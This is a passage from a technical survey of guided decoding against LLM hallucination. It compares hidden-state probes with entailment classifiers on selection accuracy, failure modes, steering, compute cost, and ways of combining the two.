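The term ½ φ(x − d) covers the case where a given candidate is faithful and scores x. The term in square brackets is the chance that another candidate scores below x, and all seven others have to do so. The factor of 8 is there because any of the eight could be the winner. Numerical integration gives these results:

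| Within-prompt AUROC | Chosen candidate is faithful |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 58% | about 60% |
| 66% | about 70% |
| 80% | about 85% |
| 90% | about 94% |
| 100% | 99.6% |

Even a mediocre ranking helps, because the guide can choose among eight candidates. Small differences in AUROC also matter. The AUROCs of 58% and 66% are close to what Chuang and colleagues' probes and lookback classifier scored on eight-token windows from a new task, although those scores were pooled. In this idealization, the 8-point gap makes a 10-point difference to a single choice. The similar gap between their XSum summaries is partly a coincidence, since a summary contains many chunks and one bad chunk can spoil it.

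### When no candidate is faithful

Candidates for the same prompt are rarely as independent as the calculation requires. In the earlier mixture, 90% of candidates are faithful for easy prompts and 10% for hard ones, and a random pick is still faithful 50% of the time. All eight candidates for a hard prompt are hallucinated with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so even a perfect guide now succeeds only 78% of the time overall. A guide with a within-prompt AUROC of 66% reaches about 57% instead of 70%, so it loses about two-thirds of its benefit over a random pick even though it ranks candidates as well as before.

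Real closed-book questions can be worse than this. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, so even a perfect guide could have picked a correct answer for at most 44%. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score improved accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 12%, which would raise an accuracy of 25% to 28%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model had never produced that answer and the researchers had to add it by hand.

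A correct answer can also be so rare that a small sample will probably miss it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) includes a question about which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. In 30 samples, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. At that rate, eight samples would include Blaenavon about 24% of the time. The paper also finds that using a probe to choose among answers improves accuracy most when the model shows no preference for the correct one.

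*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) groups errors by whether at least one sampled answer is correct, much as Simhi and colleagues did. It warns that this shows whether sampling can produce the correct answer, not whether the model knows the fact.

Suresh and colleagues used CLAP to flag greedy answers as hallucinated, then replaced the flagged answers. On average across three models and two datasets, 42.1% of the greedy answers were correct. Replacing flagged answers with random samples raised this only to 42.7%. Replacing them with answers from DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of different layers, raised it to 53.8%, compared with 49.1% for using DoLa on every question. The detection method was the same for both kinds of replacement, so the difference between 42.7% and 53.8% came from the quality of the replacements.

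For Llama-7B on trivia questions, random replacement lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 51.8%. CLAP flagged 36% of the greedy answers, and about three-quarters of those were wrong, but only about one in ten of the replacements was correct. The system always accepted the replacement, whereas a guide that compared the two scores could have kept the original. A version that declined to answer when CLAP flagged both answers avoided part of the problem. With DoLa, it declined 26% of the trivia questions, and 71.3% of its remaining answers were correct.

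This limit should matter less for contextual hallucination, because the model can take the facts from the source instead of recalling them. There may still be no faithful candidate if the model makes the same error about the source every time.

### Scores at the extremes

A detection benchmark weights every example equally, but guided generation keeps only the candidate that the classifier scores highest. That candidate may be the most faithful, or the classifier may have scored it too high. The more candidates there are, the more likely one of them triggers a rare error in the classifier.

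Suppose half of all candidates are hallucinated, and a classifier is perfect except that it gives its highest possible score to 4% of the hallucinated ones, or 2% of all candidates. Its AUROC is 96%. If the guide picks the highest-scoring of eight independent candidates, it picks a faithful one about 85% of the time. With 256 candidates, at least one hallucinated candidate almost certainly gets the top score, and the guide picks a faithful one less than 1% of the time. Real faults need not be this severe, but a fault that hardly affects the AUROC can ruin selection from a large pool.

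The guide therefore creates its own distribution shift, even if the prompts and the model are the same as in training. One sign is that the guide's own score rises but other measures don't, as happened when Wan and colleagues ranked summaries by a single metric. Guiding generation in chunks adds another shift, because each chosen chunk becomes part of the context for the next. The classifier soon has to score continuations of text it selected, although it was trained on continuations of unguided text.

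The best evidence on large pools comes from *Features as Rewards*. Its system uses probes on the hidden states of Gemma-3-12B-IT to find and repair hallucinated claims in long answers:

1. One probe locates checkable claims, and a second estimates whether each claim is hallucinated.
2. For each flagged claim, the model writes several proposals, each of which maintains, retracts or corrects the claim.
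3. A majority vote among the proposals decides between retraction and correction.
4. Separate probes for retractions and corrections grade the proposals of the winning kind, and the system uses the one with the highest score.

The share of successful repairs kept rising up to 256 proposals, with no sign that the probes were choosing proposals that scored well only by chance. At 256, the share was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded its own proposals in words. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the probes' training labels and judged the repairs, so it could miss any errors the probes had learned from it. Good candidates are also easier to find in this task, because a model that doesn't know the right fact can still retract the wrong one.

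The probe that flags hallucinated claims had an AUROC of 94% in validation, but detection was still a bottleneck because the probe caught only 56% of hallucinations at the threshold used in the evaluation. With 32 proposals per flagged claim, the system corrected 22% of the hallucinations it caught, retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%.

### From good chunks to a good text

A guide that scores chunks can have a large effect on the whole text. If a text has ten chunks and each is independently faithful with probability 0.90, the whole text is faithful 35% of the time. A guide that raises the probability for each chunk to 0.95 increases this to 60%, but the other 40% of texts still contain an error.

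Real chunks are not independent, and a faithful chunk can lead the model into an error. If a source reports that a committee awarded a prize but doesn't name the winner, the chunk "The committee awarded the prize to" contains nothing false, yet it leaves the model to supply a name. Lookahead can detect this problem, unlike a classifier that scores only the current chunk.

A text made entirely of faithful chunks can still repeat itself, leave out the main point, or put two true statements together in a way that suggests a false connection. A guide that always picks the safest chunk also tends to favour vague text, which is why Zohrabi and colleagues' caption guide also rewarded correct objects.

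However, good early choices can improve the rest of the text. *Features as Rewards* reports a 58% reduction in hallucination when the system used 32 proposals per claim and inserted the chosen repairs while the model was still writing. Of the 58 points, 13 came from the repairs themselves and 35 from their effect on what the model wrote next. The other 10 came from reinforcement learning, which used the probes' scores as rewards and made the model hallucinate less even without repairs. When the system made the repairs but didn't insert them into the text, the total reduction was 31%.

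With inserted repairs, the number of checkable claims per answer fell only from 63.6 to 59.1, so the 58% reduction did not come mainly from the model saying less. Repeated or severe repairs occasionally made the text degenerate. Choosing among the 32 proposals contributed little, since the reduction was only slightly smaller without this step. The result is therefore good evidence for using probes to find errors and to train a model, but weaker evidence for using them to choose among candidates.

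### Choosing outputs and editing activations

A hidden-state probe can also be used to edit the model's activations, which is often called steering. Steering needs a stronger assumption than guided decoding. In guided decoding, the score only has to correlate with faithfulness, because it is used to choose among candidates the model has already written. Steering assumes that changing the activations in the direction the probe has learned will make the model write something more truthful. A probe can be accurate even if this assumption is false, because the activations it reads may correlate with truthfulness without causing it.

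Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested steering on seven models ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to trivia questions, and added or subtracted multiples of it at one layer, just before the model began its answer. None of the six strengths they tried corrected any wrong answers in any model.

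A rate of exactly 0% is surprising, especially since it was the same when the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which alone should correct a few errors by luck. The paper doesn't report how often steering changed the answers at all, so a technical fault is possible. Roy and colleagues note that they tested only a single edit at one position, and that a different kind of edit might work.

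The probes were also too weak to show what an accurate detector can do. Their AUROC ranged from 58% to 73%, and the model's confidence in its own answer was a better detector for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. (For the largest Pythia model, the confidence measure's lead is 10 points in the results table but 16 points in the text.) The direction may also have reflected the difficulty of the question more than the truth of the answer. If so, steering along it might make the model represent a hard question as an easy one, but that would not supply the missing fact.

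Alnuhait and colleagues had more success with a learned edit. When their classifier predicts a hallucination, a second neural network calculates a change to the hidden state of the question's last token at one layer. For training questions the model had answered wrongly, this network learned to move the hidden state towards the one the model has after processing both the question and the correct answer. The edit can differ from question to question, while Roy and colleagues added the same direction every time.

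GPT-4o compared the edited and unedited answers to Natural Questions and preferred the edited ones in at least 60% of cases for every model. On average, the edited answers had a 34.4% higher win rate than the unedited ones, which does not mean that editing removed 34.4% of the errors. Alnuhait and colleagues rejected exact matching because it ignores partial improvements. If the correct answer is May 2024, for example, they consider "May" better than "2025". Roy and colleagues counted only exact matches, so both answers would have failed their test.

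The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Adding a fixed direction to the hidden state corrected nothing by a strict measure, while a network trained on correct answers produced improvements by a lenient one. Neither result shows how well a probe would choose among finished answers. One version of Alnuhait and colleagues' method comes closer to using the classifier as a guide. It generates up to 30 random variants of the edit and uses the classifier to select the most promising hidden state. But this happens before the model has written anything, so the method still doesn't compare answers.

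### Decoding methods on instruction-tuned models

Methods that worked on older models may also help newer ones less. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, compared 15 methods, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The methods include DoLa, steering, learned adjustments to token probabilities, and prompts that make the model reason or revise. None uses a classifier to choose among candidates, so the study is only indirect evidence about guided decoding.

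With greedy decoding, the model gave answers that were both truthful and informative to 61.1% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. The best learned adjustment scored 2.0 points lower and sampling at a temperature of 0.3 scored 1.0 point higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The best of seven DoLa settings scored 1 point below greedy decoding on 200 questions, although earlier work reported gains of 12 to 17 points on LLaMA models without this kind of training. Steering scored 2 points below greedy decoding, but it was tested on only 100 questions, too few to show whether it did harm. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the score by 12 points on 200 questions.

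Contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which one model assigns a higher probability than another does, raised truthfulness by making the model say less. On 100 questions, 93% of its answers were truthful, compared with 66% for greedy decoding. But only 61% were informative, compared with 69% for greedy decoding, and 57% were both truthful and informative, compared with 59%. A guide that rewards only the absence of errors could have the same effect.

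The results also depended on the judge. When the model criticized and revised its own answers, its score rose by 3.1 points with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and by 2.7 with a Qwen model, but fell by 3.9 with GPT-6 Astra, though all three judged the same text. No judge found a clear difference when the revision was shorter than the original answer, but when it was longer, the score rose by 7.1 points with Llama and fell by 7.4 with GPT-6 Astra. Sun had no human labels, so the study cannot show which judge was right. Judges could also disagree about guides that change the length of the text. Most reported gains from guided decoding were measured by a single judge model, and another judge may not find them.

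## Cost, access to the model, and combining the two guides

Guided decoding discards most of the text it generates. Chuang and colleagues used chunks of eight tokens, with eight candidates for each chunk. At these settings, a 128-token answer takes 16 rounds. The model generates 64 tokens per round, or 1,024 in all, and the decoder discards 896 of them. The guide scores eight candidates per round, or 128 in all.

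### Where the time goes

A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes, so processing 1,024 tokens with a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 trillion operations. A hidden-state probe adds only about five million operations to average the states and take one dot product per candidate.

An entailment classifier processes the source again for every candidate. With a 500-token source, 128 calls cover about 65,000 tokens. The large entailment model in the 2024 comparison has 86 million parameters and was large only in its training data. It would need about 11 trillion operations to process those tokens, nearly as many as generating the candidates. A classifier with 435 million parameters would need 57 trillion.

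These counts exaggerate the classifier's share of the time, because the model generates tokens one at a time while a classifier processes its whole input at once. A graphics processor can generate the eight candidates in parallel, so only 128 steps run in sequence. At 25 milliseconds per step, the speed Ryu and colleagues measured for greedy decoding with Llama-3.1-8B, those steps take 3.2 seconds.

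*Grounding Probes* reports 53 and 81 milliseconds per response for two text-based detectors with 150 and 396 million parameters. At those speeds, 128 separate calls would take 7 to 10 seconds, longer than generating the candidates. If the classifier scored each round's eight candidates as one batch, and a batch took no longer than a single call, the total would be about one second. Generation therefore takes most of the time with a probe, but with an entailment classifier it does so only if the classifier is small and works in batches. Chunks of 16 tokens would halve the number of calls, and Chuang and colleagues' entailment guide also did best on XSum with chunks of that length.

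Long sources require more compute because a classifier with a short input limit has to run on each part separately. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a detector that tests each claim against up to 31 passages. These tests still take less compute than having a language model extract the claims. However, the detector checks each response only once, while a chunk-level guide with 31 passages would need 3,968 classifier passes for one answer.

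Lookahead multiplies the number of tokens the model must generate. The model generates eight texts of 128 tokens in the first round, eight of 120 in the second, and so on down to eight of 8, for a total of 8 × (128 + 120 + … + 8) = 8,704 tokens.

| Method | Tokens written | Steps in sequence | Classifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| Reranking eight whole answers | 1,024 | 128 | 8 |
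| Eight-token chunks | 1,024 | 128 | 128 |
| Eight-token chunks with lookahead | 8,704 | 1,088 | 128 |
| Single tokens with lookahead | about 65,000 | about 8,100 | 1,024 |

The last row shows why Wan and colleagues turned to distillation. Reranking takes the least compute of the ways to use an entailment classifier, since it needs only eight calls.

The SelfCheck consistency test is also slow because it needs extra answers from the model. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, SelfCheck used five extra answers per example and took 441 seconds for 100 examples, although scoring took only 51 milliseconds per example. A probe took 13 seconds, but its AUROC was 53.2%, compared with 77.0% for SelfCheck. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that generating SelfCheck's ten extra answers takes about ten minutes of processor time per prompt.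 A guide that reranks whole answers already has several answers to compare, so it could add a consistency check in little more than the scoring time.

### Access and labels

An entailment classifier needs only text, so it can guide a closed model. To guide it chunk by chunk, the user must also be able to supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. If the service doesn't allow that, the classifier can still rerank whole answers.

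A probe normally requires running the generating model on hardware where its hidden states are accessible. An observer model avoids this requirement, but it has to process every candidate, so the probe loses most of its advantage in compute. This processing took 60 to 198 milliseconds per response in *Grounding Probes*.

When the generating model changes, a probe needs refitting, but not always new labels, because a label describes a text and any model can process that text. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was within 2 points of that of a detector trained on Mistral's own answers. This result covers only one pair of models, but it suggests trying the old labels before collecting new ones. Once the labels exist, fitting is quick. *Grounding Probes* reports that it took 14 to 50 minutes for about 15,000 responses on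 one processor.

Probes may not need refitting after further training of the same model. In *Features as Rewards*, probes trained on the original Gemma model chose repairs about equally well using hidden states from that model or from the model after reinforcement learning. That test used a single run.

The first set of labels can be cheap if the source text is available. Chuang and colleagues paid about $16 for GPT-4o to label 2,655 answers. Checking facts on the web costs far more, and a probe saves money because only its training set needs to be checked this way. In *Features as Rewards*, computing rewards with probes for 300 steps of reinforcement learning cost about $3,818, and the paper estimates that Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost $344,064. The probes' training labels also came from Gemini, and their cost would add to the $3,818.

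Labels from a language model are cheap, but they can be wrong. In Obeso and colleagues' data, a human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 42 of 50 items (84%). With so few items, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

### What a person can check

If an entailment classifier compares each output sentence with each source sentence, as in Falke and colleagues' method, the system can display the source sentence with the highest entailment probability. A person who saw the false sentence about Malcolm Fraser's home next to its source would quickly spot the error. This doesn't explain the classifier's score, but it lets people check the score themselves.

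Showing the relevant source sentence works for entailment and contradiction. If the verdict is "neutral", there is no sentence to show, so a person has to search the source to confirm that the support is missing. A classifier that takes the whole source as one premise returns only a number, so finding the relevant sentence takes another step.

A probe's score is a sum of thousands of products, and a single product usually means nothing that a person could check against the source. Token-level probes are somewhat more useful because they can highlight a suspicious name or date for a person to look up, but the highlight provides no evidence about whether the name or date is wrong.

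### Training a probe on text-based checks

One way to combine the two approaches is to train the probe on labels from a text-based checker, so that only the probe has to run during generation. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) did this without human labels. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD v2, where some questions have no answer in the passage.

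They labelled each answer in two ways. The first method accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or if the similarity in meaning between the two, measured with the small language model MiniLM, was at least 0.72. For unanswerable questions, it accepted only phrases such as "not enough information". In the second method, Mistral-7B-Instruct judged whether the passage fully supported the answer. The paper describes the two labels as combined, but they trained the probes only on Mistral's labels. The table gives results for 5,000 held-out answers and the time to score one answer.

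| Probe | AUROC | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on the average of all layers and tokens | 74.4% | 1.7 |
| Separate small network for each layer | 80.7% | 1.6 |
| Transformer over all layers and tokens together | 84.9% | 6.7 |
| Transformer within layers, then across layers | 85.8% | 4.0 |
| Attention across layers, then a transformer over tokens | 82.9% | 4.7 |

Generating an answer took 4.33 seconds, and even the slowest probe added less than 0.2% to that time. The larger probes did better, but the study did not test a logistic regression on one middle layer, which Lee and colleagues found hard to beat. So the study doesn't show that the extra complexity is necessary.

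The paper reports no human check of the labels, so the scores appear to measure how well the probes predict Mistral's labels. If Mistral consistently labels a certain kind of error as correct, the probe will learn to do the same. The text-based baselines are also suspect. Similarity to the reference answer had an AUROC of 41% to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance, most likely because the researchers entered it with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign gives 58% to 59%, which narrows the probes' lead.

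Salehmohamed and colleagues did not use the probes to guide decoding. Their data are poorly suited to it because each question has only one greedy answer, and a probe could score well just by recognizing unanswerable questions. *Features as Rewards* provides better evidence that text-based labels can train a useful guide. In that paper, selecting repairs with probes trained on Gemini's labels gave better results than selecting them with Gemma's own written grades.

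### Using both scores

Nobody appears to have tested an entailment classifier and a hidden-state probe together to guide generation away from hallucination. *Grounding Probes* combines a similar pair, but to detect hallucination rather than guide generation. It averages the score of an observer-model probe with that of LettuceDetect, a text-based classifier trained to mark unsupported spans. On RAGTruth, the AUROC was 89.4% for the probe, 86.4% for LettuceDetect and 92.4% for the average. Equal weights scored within 0.1 points of the best weights.

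Averaging helps because the two detectors have different weaknesses. On summaries, LettuceDetect scored 74.6% and the probe 83.8%, while on text written from data tables LettuceDetect was slightly ahead. This benefit may not hold for a general entailment classifier, since LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth. A small version of MiniCheck scored only 66.3% on the same responses, and the study did not average it with the probe. RAGTruth contains responses by six models to every prompt, so the same scores could be used to measure how often the average picks a faithful response from the six, but the paper does not report this.

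It did test sending only LettuceDetect's uncertain cases to the probe. This raised AUROC by 2 to 3 points over LettuceDetect alone but lowered the best achievable F1 by 3 to 4 points. The researchers attribute the drop in F1 to mixing scores with different distributions. A guide would have the same problem if a probe scored some candidates in a round and an entailment classifier scored others, because a 0.7 from one may not mean the same as a 0.7 from the other.

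A probe could pick its top two of eight candidates and the entailment classifier could then choose between them, which would avoid mixing their scores. That would cut the classifier's calls from 128 to 32 but would not reduce the number of generated tokens. The probe could also discard the only faithful candidate. If one of the eight is faithful and scores follow the normal distributions used earlier, a probe with a within-prompt AUROC of 58% would keep that candidate 34% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. A probe with an AUROC of 80% would keep it 65% of the time.

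Using a probe to decide when to guide would save more compute. The model would write each chunk once, and the decoder would sample eight alternatives and call the entailment classifier only if the probe flagged that chunk. If the probe flagged 4 of the 16 chunks, the model would write 128 + 4 × 64 = 384 tokens instead of 1,024, and the classifier would make 32 calls. Hallucinations the probe missed would stay in the text, and the probe in *Features as Rewards* missed 44% of hallucinations. *Features as Rewards* proposes a related design as future work, in which a verifier that takes more compute takes over when the probe's output is uncertain.

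Obeso and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token's probe score passed a threshold. The answers it still gave were more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in hallucination meant losing about half of the correct answers. A second check with an entailment classifier might be worthwhile because it could recover some of those answers if a source were available.

Existing systems of this kind screen with text-based classifiers. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software in which one classifier decides whether a request needs fact-checking, a second marks suspicious spans, and an entailment model examines only those spans. The expected cost per request is

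C₁ + p × (C₂ + k × C₃)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the costs of the three classifiers, p is the share of requests that need checking, and k is the average number of marked spans. If p is 0.5, the second and third stages cost half as much as they would without screening. This is a calculation, not a measured saving.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested a two-stage check. An entailment model decided every claim on which its confidence exceeded 0.99, about 40% of them, and a language model judged the rest. The combination scored 94.0% on 659 general claims and 86.2% on 279 scientific ones, while the language model alone scored 93.3% and 85.9%. These differences amount to only a few claims, so the benefit is making about 40% fewer calls to the language model. The strict threshold matters because, on the general claims, the entailment model was right 98% of the time when its confidence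 was above 0.99 but only about 68% of the time when it was between 0.90 and 0.95.

The nearest test of a combined guide used mathematics and other reasoning tasks. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a linear scorer called SWIFT to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions. SWIFT computes a score and a weight for each token from its hidden states at all layers, then rates the solution by the weighted average of the scores. It has at most 300,000 parameters, while the text-based scorers they compared it with have 7 to 13 billion.

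On the MATH dataset, SWIFT's choices were correct 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the best text-based scorer. On the easier GSM8K dataset, SWIFT led a text-based scorer fine-tuned on the same kind of solutions by only 0.6 points. Guo, Yang and colleagues report that combining SWIFT with a text-based scorer improved the choices further. Whether this carries over to hallucination is uncertain, because their text-based scorers judge the quality of a solution and do not compare it with a source.
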